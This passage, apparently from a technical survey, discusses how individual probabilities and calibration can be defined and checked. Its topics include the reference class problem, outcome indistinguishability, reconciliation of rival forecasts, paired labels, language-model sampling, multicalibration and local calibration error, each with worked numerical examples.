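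It is also easy to confuse an uncertain outcome with an uncertain probability. Dawid discusses an example from Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), critics of statistical forecasts of violence, in which a player wins a card game unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They calculated that over 10,000 deals the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time, but that for a single deal the 95% interval runs from 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that a single deal is either a win, with probability 75%, or a loss, and that no such interval usefully describes this. We know the probability from the composition of the deck, however few deals we see.

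For patients, we have nothing like a deck of cards that we could inspect to find each one's risk. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) point out that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, even if nobody can observe those. But, as at clinic A, many different sets of individual risks have the same average.

### The reference class problem

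When the mechanism is unknown, people usually take the frequency among similar cases as the probability. But every case is similar to others in several ways, and each way of grouping them may give a different frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn discussed it as early as 1866.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, quote a version of a well-known example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout, the only one there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 10% if we go by the scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians. (With exactly these figures, the counts give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people did, so somebody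 who is both must have paid. If 11 people had paid, the puzzle would be genuine.)

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable data. That does not settle Alfred's case, because neither class, scouts or Canadians, is a subset of the other, and Alfred is the only Canadian scout.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability face this problem as well, not just those that define probability as frequency. Hájek separates a metaphysical question (what is Alfred's probability?) from an epistemological one (which probability should we rely on?). Hájek answers the first by arguing that probability is always relative to a condition. There is a probability of not paying given that someone is a scout and another given that someone is Canadian, but no unconditional probability.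 The second question remains, since anyone deciding whether to accuse Alfred must still choose which probability to use.

The same thing happens in medicine. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) responds to a proposal to treat a patient's probability as a credence (a degree of belief) instead of a propensity (a tendency in the world). The paper argues that this does not help, because a doctor still has to know which objective considerations should constrain the belief. In calibration notation, P(Y = 1 | x) depends on what x includes. Adding a blood test to a hospital's records changes a patient's true conditional probability, even though the patient's body is the same.

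### From groups to individuals and back

Dawid tries two ways of connecting group frequencies to individual risks, the first of which starts with the group. Suppose a forecaster has no reason to distinguish between the cases, so reordering them would not change any of the forecaster's probabilities. Such cases are called exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that this forecaster must expect the frequency to approach a limit and, on learning that limit, must use it as the probability for each case.

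This justifies moving from the group to the individual, but only while the forecaster knows nothing that sets the individual apart. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. The forecaster could reasonably measure Karl's risk of failing by his failure rate in all his other exams, or by the failure rate of all the other students in statistics. These rates will usually differ, and neither reflects everything the forecaster knows about Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty. A life insurer has the same problem with a customer called Sam, because it knows too much about him to treat him as interchangeable with the other people in its files.

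Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency would settle on a "deep" risk as more details about Sam were added. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because fewer people match Sam with each added detail, until only Sam is left. Even a coin toss might be predictable given enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, and its deep probability would then be 0 or 1.

The second route starts with individual forecasts and specifies which group frequencies they must match. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but not on the odd-numbered days alone. Dawid's stricter standard requires the forecasts to match the frequency on every subset of days that one could select using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters have the same information and both meet this standard, the difference between their forecasts must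 shrink to zero over time, so it seems that group frequencies can determine individual probabilities.

However, they do so only in the limit. A forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of days and still meet the standard, so the standard never determines the probability of rain tomorrow. No method can guarantee forecasts that meet it, for the reason Oakes found in 1985. The forecasts also depend on the information used. Someone who knows the wind speed as well as past rainfall will get different numbers, and both sets can be valid. This has the advantage that a 40% forecast can be correct even if the weather is completely deterministic, as long as the forecaster does not know the causes that determine it.

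Dawid illustrates his practical advice with Cain, a prisoner who has applied for parole. A forecast that uses everything known about Cain might be more informative, but there would be too few similar cases to check it against. A court may prefer a forecast based on a few characteristics, perhaps ones that the law specifies, because it can be checked against outcomes.

### Forecasts that survive a stated set of tests

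Dwork and colleagues do not require forecasts to match true individual probabilities. They ask whether anyone could tell the real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the forecasts. For each input x, let Y be the real outcome and let Ỹ be a simulated one, which is 1 with probability f(x). A test A looks at a case and answers yes or no. The forecaster f is outcome indistinguishable, up to a tolerance ε, for a family of tests if every test A in the family satisfies

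|P(A says yes to x and Y) − P(A says yes to x and Ỹ)| ≤ ε.

At the two clinics, 90% of patients at clinic A and 50% at clinic B are ill. One test counts the patients who attend clinic A and are ill. With real outcomes, this is 45% of all patients. With outcomes simulated from the model that gives everyone 0.7, it is 35%, and the difference of 0.1 shows that the model is wrong. The model that gives 0.9 at clinic A and 0.5 at clinic B passes this test exactly. But if men are half of clinic A's patients and all of them are ill, a test that counts ill men at clinic A would find 25% of all patients with real outcomes and 22.5% with outcomes simulated from this second model.

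The tests can have different degrees of access to the forecaster. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. At the first level, the board sees only patients' files with real or simulated outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each file. At the third, it may also ask for predictions about patients of its own choosing, and at the fourth, it may read the code. The first two levels are closely related to calibration in many groups at once, and a forecaster that passes the tests at these levels need not be much more complex than the tests themselves. At the last two levels, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, it sometimes has to be far more complex. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a program instead of giving them only its past predictions.

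The definition compares forecasts with outcomes and works whether Nature is random or deterministic. Even in the fixed-outcome population, a forecast of 0.7 for everyone passes every feasible test if no feasible computation can identify who will fall ill. Whether a forecast passes also depends on the family of tests, and an analyst may later devise a new test.

### Two forecasters who disagree

A rival forecaster can provide new tests. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) show in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two models disagree about many people, at least one of the models can be refuted. Their procedure starts with two models whose predictions differ by more than ε for a share α of the population.

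1. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher number from those to whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains α/2 of the population or more.
2. Measure the rate of the outcome in that group. The two models' average predictions for it are more than ε apart, so at least one of them must be off by at least ε/2.
3. Shift the refuted model's predictions for the whole group by the measured gap, Δ. This lowers its Brier score by the group's share of the population times Δ².
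4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of the population. Because the Brier score cannot fall below zero, this takes a limited number of rounds.

For the two calibrated models in the clinic example, the first step separates the patients by clinic. The model that gives everyone 0.7 is 0.2 too low at clinic A, and correcting it there lowers its Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Correcting it at clinic B, where it is 0.2 too high, lowers the score by another 0.02. The score has then fallen from 0.21 to 0.17, and the two models agree.

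The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much each record contains, even if it lists the position of every molecule in a person's body. In Roth and Tolbert's example, both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1 and should end up within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. They estimate that this takes about 34,000 cases, but their formula omits constant factors. The explicit worst-case bound that Roth and colleagues proved for a simpler analysis is around a billion cases for an ε of 0.05 and agreement on only 90% of people. The procedure may need far fewer than a billion cases in practice, but 34,000 are not guaranteed to be enough.

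Reconciliation also cannot establish that the shared forecast is true. The procedure stops once the two models agree on 0.9 at clinic A, even though the true rate might be 100% for men and 80% for women. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from a rainfall record whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or the rainy days were chosen at random in advance. But if someone knew the pattern, their forecasts would have a lower Brier score on new data, and anyone forecasting 50% would have to concede. Earlier theoretical work found a similar contrast. Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass any test that a true expert is guaranteed to pass, but later work found tests that can tell the two apart when both make forecasts.

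The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues call one of them Kasey, who belongs to the last 1% and gains nothing from the agreement about everyone else. They admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest that such people are few enough to be given more attention, for instance from a panel of experts, or the benefit of the doubt. Roth and Tolbert therefore claim to have solved the reference class problem only "at scale", for models that make many predictions. The problem is as hard as before for a single prediction, such as the one about Alfred at the rodeo.

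### Observing the same case again

All these difficulties come from having only one outcome per input. Höltgen and Williamson note that if every input had many outcomes, an analyst could compare each prediction with the frequency at that input, although that much data would arguably make a machine-learning model unnecessary.

It takes a surprising number of outcomes to check even one prediction. Suppose a model gives an input 0.7, and we want to know whether the true figure is 0.8. We allow a 5% risk of rejecting 0.7 when it is correct, and want an 80% chance of rejecting it when the truth is 0.8. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 80% lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. The standard deviation of the observed share in n outcomes is √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap of 0.1 must therefore cover 1.645 of these standard deviations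 at p = 0.7 and 0.842 of them at p = 0.8, which gives

n = ((1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² = ((0.754 + 0.337) / 0.1)² ≈ 119.

With 119 independent outcomes, we would reject a probability of 0.7 if the event occurred in more than about 76.9% of them. Telling 0.70 from 0.71 in the same way takes about 12,900 outcomes.

The calculation assumes that the probability stays the same from one observation to the next. Dawid uses a variation on Karl's examination to show how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose each failure damages Karl's confidence and each pass improves it. We can represent this with an urn that starts with one red ball for passing and one green ball for failing. After each draw, we put the ball back and add another of the same colour. In the long run, the share of failures settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is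 a 40% chance that it ends up below 0.2 or above 0.8, even though the chance of failure on the first draw was 50%. An observer with a long record of resits could measure Karl's failure rate very precisely and still learn little about his chance on the first attempt, because the resits themselves produced that rate. A heart attack likewise changes a patient, so later observations may not reveal the patient's risk at the time of the model's prediction.

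### What a second label reveals

Repetition is easier when the outcome is a label that somebody assigns. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability for each scan in a large set. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half show bones that clearly need a cast and half show bones that clearly do not. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "yes" in both situations. A second independent label for each scan distinguishes them, because the doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but about none of the clear ones.

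The same calculation works for scans with a prediction of 0.7.

| True probabilities among the scans | Both "yes" | Labels differ | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.7 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| 70% at 1, 30% at 0 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The variance of the true conditional probabilities equals the share of double "yes" minus the square of the share of single "yes". In the second row it is 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04. This is the grouping loss, which we could find in the two-clinic example only by splitting the patients by clinic. With pairs of labels, we can find it even if the data don't record the clinic. By the same method as before, distinguishing the second row from the first takes 229 pairs, each from a different scan, whereas no number of single labels would be enough.

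A second label per scan shows how much the true probabilities vary across scans, but not which scan has which probability. If half of the scans are at 0.9 and half at 0.5, we don't know which half a given scan belongs to, and finding out would take many labels for that scan. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore have a model predict a mixture, such as "half 0.9, half 0.5", instead of a single number. The model has higher-order calibration if the mixture matches the actual spread of true probabilities among the inputs that receive it. With k labels per input, one can estimate the average of the true probabilities, the average of their squares, and so on up to the kth power. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

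From such a mixture they split the model's uncertainty into two parts. One part, called aleatoric, comes from the cases themselves, and the other, called epistemic, comes from the model's ignorance. If H(p) is the entropy of a probability p, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty, then

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + remainder.

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. For the scans with a prediction of 50%, the total is 1 bit, which is all aleatoric if every scan is ambiguous and all epistemic if every scan is clear. Under higher-order calibration, the split is correct on average over the inputs that receive the same mixture.

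*Experts Don't Cheat* also studies the case of two labels. It trains a model to predict pairs of answers and lets it "cheat" by seeing the first answer before it predicts the second. If the model's first prediction already equals the true probability, seeing the answer does not change its prediction. In the second row of the table, a calibrated model would predict "yes" with probability 0.7 at first and 0.53/0.7 = 0.757 after seeing one "yes". The paper multiplies the first probability by the increase, which again gives the variance, 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.04. It also proves that, for yes-or-no answers, paired labels are enough to construct useful confidence intervals for the true probabilities without any assumption about how those probabilities vary. Barber's impossibility result does not apply because it concerns data with one label per input.

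Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that health outcomes do not come in pairs, because they happen once per patient. Two doctors' opinions are evidence of how likely a randomly chosen doctor is to recommend a cast, which is different from observing two outcomes. If both doctors learned the same mistaken rule, their agreement does not show that the bone needs a cast.

### Repeated answers from a language model

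A language model is an unusual case, because a single input really does have a probability attached to it. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program draws one at random, over and over, until the answer is complete. Running the same prompt again with fresh random numbers gives an independent draw from the same distribution. If we can check the answers, the share of correct ones is as measurable as the bias of a coin, and 119 samples are enough to tell 0.7 from 0.8. (If the program always takes the most probable piece of text instead of drawing at random, the share is simply 0 or 1.)

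This probability belongs to the prompt, the model and its settings. Any answer the model has already given is either right or wrong. Suppose a user asks for digit 5,641 of π and the model answers 7 in 70 of 100 samples. The model is right 70% of the time if the digit is 7 and at most 30% of the time if it is 4, but the samples are the same in both cases. More samples would measure how often the model answers 7 more precisely, but would provide no further information about π.

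Saying that the user can be 70% confident in the answer "7" is therefore a claim about a group, for example that 70% of answers with this much agreement among samples are correct. The group might contain questions about π, all arithmetic questions or everything users ask, and the share of correct answers may be different in each, which is Alfred's problem again. Rewording the question can also change the figure, since a new wording is a new input.

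The probability that a model gives to one particular response is an even worse guide. *Experts Don't Cheat* points out that the response "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model cannot identify the digit, or because there are many other good replies, such as "Sure, it's an odd number". The paper's method of predicting pairs of responses can separate these two explanations. If the model cannot identify the digit and gives each of the ten possibilities 10%, then adding an expert's answer of "7" to its input should raise the probability of a second "7" to nearly 100%. If it can identify the digit and gives "That is 7" a probability of 20% only because there are other ways to reply, adding an expert's reply in those words should leave the probability at 20%.

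The ratio of the two probabilities sets a minimum on how often an expert might give the response. Let p be the true probability that an expert would give a certain response, which varies among the questions that the model cannot tell apart. Let m be the model's first probability for that response, and q its probability after seeing the response once. If the model predicts pairs with perfect calibration, m equals the average of p, and m × q equals the average of p². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, p must then be above zero for at least a fraction m/q of those questions. For the model that has learned the digit, the ratio is 1, so practically none of its responses are ones that an expert would never give. For the model that is guessing, the ratio is 0.1, so up to 90% of its responses may be ones that an expert would never give, which matches the error rate of a random guess among ten digits.

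In 2024 experiments with artificial language tasks, tests of this kind reliably detected false statements, although the models had seen none in training. The guarantee covers the whole set of questions that the model cannot tell apart, so it does not show whether a particular answer is correct. It also depends on experts answering each question twice, independently, and the tests measure agreement with those experts. If the experts share a misconception, the model can learn to repeat it with a ratio close to 1.

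## How small can the group be on which calibration is checked?

When each patient has only one outcome, we can check calibration only by pooling patients. We learn more about each patient from a smaller pool, but chance affects the result more. Höltgen and Williamson show that for K independent cases, the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency has a variance of E[p(1 − p)]/K, even if every prediction equals the true conditional probability p. If p is 0.7 for each of 100 patients, the standard deviation is √(0.21/100) = 0.046, and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that, or 0.037. The average absolute gap is 0.11 for 10 patients and 0.012 for 1,000.

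### Named groups

Suppose a hospital has outcomes for 10,000 patients and wants to check 20 groups, each containing 5% of them. Each group then has 500 patients, and sorting it into ten bins by prediction puts about 50 in each bin. If the patients in a bin have a true chance of 0.7, the observed rate will differ from 0.7 by an average of 0.05 through luck alone. Across all 200 bins, if they were separate and of this kind, the largest gap would typically be nearly 0.2, as large as the real error at each of the two clinics. The largest gap is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless the analyst allows for the number of bins checked.

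A list of groups also covers only those that somebody thought of, and it becomes very long if it includes combinations of attributes. With thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 438,480 groups defined by four facts, such as women over 60 who smoke and have diabetes.

### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a way to handle so many groups at once. They were concerned about discrimination, because a bank could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the members most likely to repay would be refused along with the rest. Calibration in every possible group would prevent this, but it would require perfect predictions.

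Multicalibration is a compromise that requires calibration in every group that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out from the data, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find people who did better than predicted. They may have been lucky, or the model may have missed something. Multicalibration counts the second case as a failure if a rule in the family could have identified these people beforehand.

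For a family of overlapping groups and a tolerance t, a predictor f is multicalibrated if

|v − average of P(Y = 1 | x) among members of S with f(x) = v| ≤ t

for every group S in the family and every prediction v, apart from values of v that few members of S receive. An algorithm can start from any model and repeat two steps:

1. Search for a group S and a prediction v for which the observed frequency differs from v by more than the tolerance.
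2. Move the predictions of those members of S to the observed frequency.

As in the reconciliation of two models, each correction lowers the Brier score, so the process must end.

Suppose the model gives 0.7 to everyone at the two clinics, and the family contains four groups: clinic A, clinic B, men and women. The algorithm raises the predictions at clinic A to 0.9 and lowers those at clinic B to 0.5. It then checks the men with a prediction of 0.9, who are exactly the men at clinic A. If all of them are ill, it raises their prediction to 1, and if 80% of the women at clinic A are ill, it lowers theirs to 0.8. The definition divides every group by prediction, so the family does not need to include "men at clinic A" as a separate group.

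A correction changes who has which prediction, so later checks depend on the results of earlier ones. Repeated use of the same data can then produce corrections that fit only that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can influence the result. For N groups that each contain at least a share s of the population, they proved that a number of labelled cases proportional to

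log N / (t^5.5 × s^1.5)

is enough. With 438,480 groups, a tolerance of 0.05 and a minimum share of 10%, this is about six billion before any constant factor. Doubling the number of groups adds only 5%, whereas halving the tolerance multiplies the figure by 45.

Later algorithms need far fewer cases. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the number of cases needed grows at best as the inverse cube of the permitted error, and at least as the inverse fourth power for the usual algorithms that search for violations and correct them. For an error of 0.05, the inverse cube gives 8,000 cases and the inverse fourth power gives 160,000, again without constants or the factor for the size of the family.

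However, the error in these rates gives small groups little weight, because it equals the calibration error within a group times the group's share of the population. A permitted error of 0.05 would let every prediction in a group of 10% be off by 0.5, and a group of less than 5% could never fail the check. To keep the error within a 10% group below 0.05, the analyst has to set the permitted error to 0.005, whose inverse cube is 8 million.

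The search can also take too long. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, in general, multicalibration is as hard as a learning problem for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some families has to grow as a power of the number of groups.

### What multicalibration adds to ordinary training

The data used for multicalibration could instead have gone into training the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, compared the two uses on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. For simple neural networks on tabular data, these algorithms did not reduce the worst group's calibration error below what ordinary training had achieved. They did help models that were poorly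 calibrated to begin with, and large image and language models. The algorithms also needed careful tuning. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that fits a rising step function to the predictions and does not use group membership, sometimes did almost as well.

In theory, ordinary training should produce good calibration. Correcting a failed check would lower the loss, so a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and is large enough to represent the corrections, should pass every check. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a precise version of this argument. Hansen and colleagues point out that the proof relies on an idealised training procedure.

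Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) at Meta report more favourable results in *MCGrad*. The user of their method names features, such as age and country, instead of groups. The method trains an ensemble of decision trees on these features and the model's prediction, then repeats this with the corrected prediction until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Across 11 public datasets, it reduced their measure of error in the worst group, out of a very large collection of groups, by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

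These tests started from a logistic regression, which leaves much more to correct than a neural network does. This may explain part of the difference from Hansen and colleagues' findings. But MCGrad also helped stronger models. In live tests on 27 of Meta's production models, all ensembles of decision trees, it significantly outperformed an ordinary recalibration method on 24. The production figures cover ranking quality, loss and average calibration, so they don't measure how much calibration improved for any particular group.

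### Local calibration error

Multicalibration still needs a family of groups or a set of features to build them from. Luo and colleagues instead place a neighbourhood around each input and give nearby cases more weight. Let φ(x) be a list of d numbers that represents the input x. The weight of another case x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ / (dγ)),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Dividing it by d gives the average difference per number, and the bandwidth γ sets the scale. A case with an average difference of γ has a weight of 0.37, and one with an average difference of 3γ has a weight of 0.05.

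The local calibration error, or LCE, is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy:

LCE(x) = |Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) × (confidenceᵢ − correctᵢ)| / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top class, and correctᵢ is 1 if that class is right for case i and 0 otherwise. The sums include only cases in the same confidence bin as x, so a patient with a confidence of 0.95 does not count as a neighbour of one with 0.7, however similar their records are.

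The same weights give a recalibration method, which Luo and colleagues call LoRe. It replaces the confidence at x with the weighted accuracy of the neighbours:

new confidence = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) × correctᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Unlike temperature scaling, LoRe also uses the input, so it can correct the two-clinic model. Suppose the clinic is the only feature, coded as 0 for A and 1 for B.

| Bandwidth γ | Weight of a patient at the other clinic | LCE at either clinic | New confidence at A | New confidence at B |
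|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

As γ grows, all weights approach 1, and the LCE approaches the ordinary gap in the confidence bin. LoRe then becomes histogram binning, a standard method that replaces the confidence of every prediction in the bin with the bin's overall accuracy.

As γ shrinks towards zero, only the closest case keeps any weight. If x itself is in the data, that case is x, and

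LCE(x) = |confidence − correct|.

When x is the only case in its neighbourhood, the measured error for a perfect prediction of 0.7 is 0.3 if the outcome occurs and 0.7 if it does not, which averages 0.42. Leaving x out of its own neighbourhood would not help, because the error would then depend on the single outcome of the nearest other case.

Luo and colleagues plot the largest LCE among all test images for a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. At small bandwidths the maximum is 1, which they describe as a worst-case individual calibration error. But this does not show that the network is miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated network would produce nearly the same value. If such a network classified 1,000 images with a confidence of 0.99, it should get about ten wrong, and each of those would have an LCE of 0.99 when the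 bandwidth is close to zero.

### How much data a neighbourhood needs

For a fixed bandwidth, Luo and colleagues proved that a sample size of order

d / (α⁴ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the LCE to within ε at every input simultaneously. Here α is a lower bound on the average weight that a randomly chosen case receives, counting cases in other confidence bins as zero. The bound has to hold even for the most isolated input. The proof assumes that the weights change smoothly with distance and that the representations φ(x) fill a limited region. The fourth power appears because the LCE is a ratio. When the denominator is as small as α, an estimate of it has to be accurate to about α²ε, and the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of that.

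With three features, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives a bound of 12 million cases, ignoring constant factors. Adding features usually makes α fall quickly, which raises the bound far more than the formula's mild direct dependence on the number of features. If the cases are spread evenly through a space of d features, halving a small bandwidth divides α by 2^d and so multiplies the bound by 16^d, or 4,096 with three features.

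The theorem is about the average error in the neighbourhood, not the error at x. Höltgen and Williamson proved that estimates of this kind converge to the individual calibration error if the neighbourhood shrinks slowly enough as the amount of data goes to infinity. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because no sample size is large enough for every population.

We can work out the best size for a neighbourhood if we assume a limit on how fast the true chance changes. Suppose a hospital has outcomes for 1,000 patients with a prediction of 0.7, whose ages are spread evenly over a 50-year range. Assume that the true chance is close to 0.7 and changes by at most 0.01 per year of age. To check the prediction for a patient aged 45, we pool everyone within h years of that age, which gives 40h patients. Their average chance differs from the chance at 45 by at most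 0.005h, and the standard deviation of their observed rate due to sampling is √(0.21/(40h)).

- For h = 1, there are 40 patients, and the two errors add up to 0.005 + 0.072 = 0.077.
- For h = 4, there are 160 patients, and the sum is 0.020 + 0.036 = 0.056.
- For h = 10, there are 400 patients, and the sum is 0.050 + 0.023 = 0.073.

The best window is close to four years on either side. With ten times as many patients, it shrinks to 1.7 years but contains about 700 people, and the sum falls to 0.026.

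### The noise floor

A kernel gives the neighbours unequal weights, so the analyst needs an effective number of neighbours. If the weights w₁, w₂, … add up to 1, this number is 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …). With 100 equal weights, the effective number is 100, but if one case has half of the total weight, the effective number is below four.

The LCE is an absolute value, so averaging it over many inputs does not cancel errors due to chance. For a perfectly calibrated model with 100 effective neighbours and p = 0.7, the mean LCE is about 0.037. This noise floor is lower when the outcome is more predictable, falling to about 0.017 at p = 0.95.

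In the best-known result from Luo and colleagues' paper, the confidence bin where the ImageNet network had the best overall calibration had an average calibration error of only 0.0061, but a mean local calibration error (LCE) of 0.0411. They conclude that the network is overconfident in some regions of the feature space and underconfident in others, and that the two cancel in the bin as a whole. That may be right, but chance could also explain the result, depending on the effective number of neighbours, which they do not report. At an accuracy of 0.7, chance alone would produce a mean LCE of 0.0411 with about 80 effective neighbours. With 1,000 it would produce only 0.012, and most of the measured value would be real.

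They also show maps on which inputs with a high LCE form patches. Chance can produce such patches too, because inputs that are close together share most of their neighbours and therefore most of their sampling error. To estimate how much LCE arises by chance, an analyst can keep the inputs and confidences, simulate outcomes as if the confidences were the true probabilities, and recompute the LCE many times. The real LCE is evidence of local miscalibration only if it is clearly larger than the simulated ones.

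### Who counts as similar

The weights depend entirely on the representation φ. If the data record age in decades and smoking as 0 or 1, a smoker aged 50 is at a distance of 1 from both a smoker aged 60 and a non-smoker aged 50. If the data record age in years, the other smoker is ten times as far from her as the non-smoker is. Analysts often rescale each feature by its range or variance so that distances don't depend on the units, but this treats every feature as equally relevant to the outcome. The choice of distance is another form of the reference class problem.

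For images, distances between raw pixels mean very little. Luo and colleagues instead take 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, and reduce them to two or three with t-SNE or to 50 with principal component analysis. The results for ImageNet depend on this choice of features, and they use a bandwidth of 0.2 for the three t-SNE features and 0.4 for the 50 principal components. An LCE is therefore meaningful only for a given representation and bandwidth. When they repeated the comparison of recalibration methods with features from three other networks, LoRe still performed best at most bandwidths.

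For tabular data, they use the classifier's own last hidden layer as the representation. This can hide the errors that the check is supposed to find. If the classifier ignores which clinic a patient attends, two patients whose records differ only in the clinic have the same representation. They are perfect neighbours at every bandwidth, and the LCE stays at zero at both clinics although the predictions are off by 0.2. A representation from another source might separate the clinics, but only if the data contain something that distinguishes them.

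Höltgen and Williamson also object that it is hard to say why closeness in a learned representation should matter morally, whereas groups defined by age or income have a meaning that people can discuss.

### Recalibration for groups nobody has named

LoRe can still improve calibration in groups the analyst has not specified. Luo and colleagues tested this by running LoRe without information about the groups, then measuring the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any group.

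In the first test, a network predicted whether a neighbourhood's crime rate was above the median, and the groups were defined by the neighbourhood's largest racial group. LoRe reduced the average worst gap over 60 training runs from 0.588 without recalibration to 0.351. In the second test, a network predicted hair colour from photographs of faces, and the groups were hair types such as wavy or receding. LoRe reduced the average worst gap over 20 runs from 0.407 to 0.165. Histogram binning, which ignores the input, reduced the gap to 0.515 in the first test and 0.218 in the second. LoRe also did better than methods that recalibrated each group separately, the best of which reached 0.423 and 0.260.

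The result for hair colour is more reliable than the one for crime because the photographs provided almost 20,000 test cases for 90 cells. The crime data had only 500 test cases for five groups with five bins each, an average of 20 per cell and far fewer in some. In a cell with three cases and a correct confidence of 0.7, a gap of 0.3 or more arises by chance more than half of the time, so some of the remaining 0.351 is probably noise.

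For hair colour, the ECE, which measures average calibration, rose from 1.8% to 2.8% even though the worst gap fell by more than half. Across four such tests, the worst gap's correlation with the ECE was between −0.20 and 0.10, while its correlation with the largest LCE was between 0.57 and 0.80. So the largest LCE can help an analyst compare models on the same data, although its value is hard to interpret.

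### Newer local methods

Luo and colleagues' LCE covers only the top class. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the probabilities of all classes. Their definition requires each predicted list of probabilities to be within a tolerance of the weighted class frequencies among the neighbours. They point out that, with finite data, this compares predictions with an estimate at a chosen bandwidth, not with the true conditional probabilities. The estimate matches the true probabilities only in the limit of unlimited data, if it converges.

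Their method trains a small additional network that produces both new probabilities and a new representation of the inputs. It minimises the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted probabilities P and the neighbours' frequencies Q. With M = (P + Q)/2, this distance is

√(½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M)).

It stays finite even if no neighbour belongs to some class to which the model assigns a nonzero probability, which is common in a small neighbourhood. A second term in the training objective pulls inputs with the same label closer together. After training, the network no longer needs to look up neighbours.

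On three image datasets, this method had the lowest mean LCE, though the margins were sometimes small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its mean LCE was 0.0079, compared with 0.0086 for the next best method. Accuracy also rose slightly on all three datasets, but an older method was better overall on average calibration. The largest LCE was still about 0.7 on two of the datasets, but that figure alone is not very informative, for the reasons given above.

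Barbera and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the LCE with three parts: the tolerance, a term for noise, and a term that grows with the distance to the neighbours. The bound is too loose to certify a model in practice. With 10,000 test cases, ten classes and 100 effective neighbours per test case, the noise term alone is 0.55 at 95% confidence.

Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, rely less on the neighbours. They first recalibrate the model with an ordinary method and then mix the result with the class frequencies among the m nearest cases:

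new probability = (1 − w) × recalibrated probability + w × local frequency.

For each new input, the method chooses the values of m and the weight w that best predict the labels of nearby cases, leaving each one out in turn. With 10,000 recalibration cases, m is between 10 and 50.

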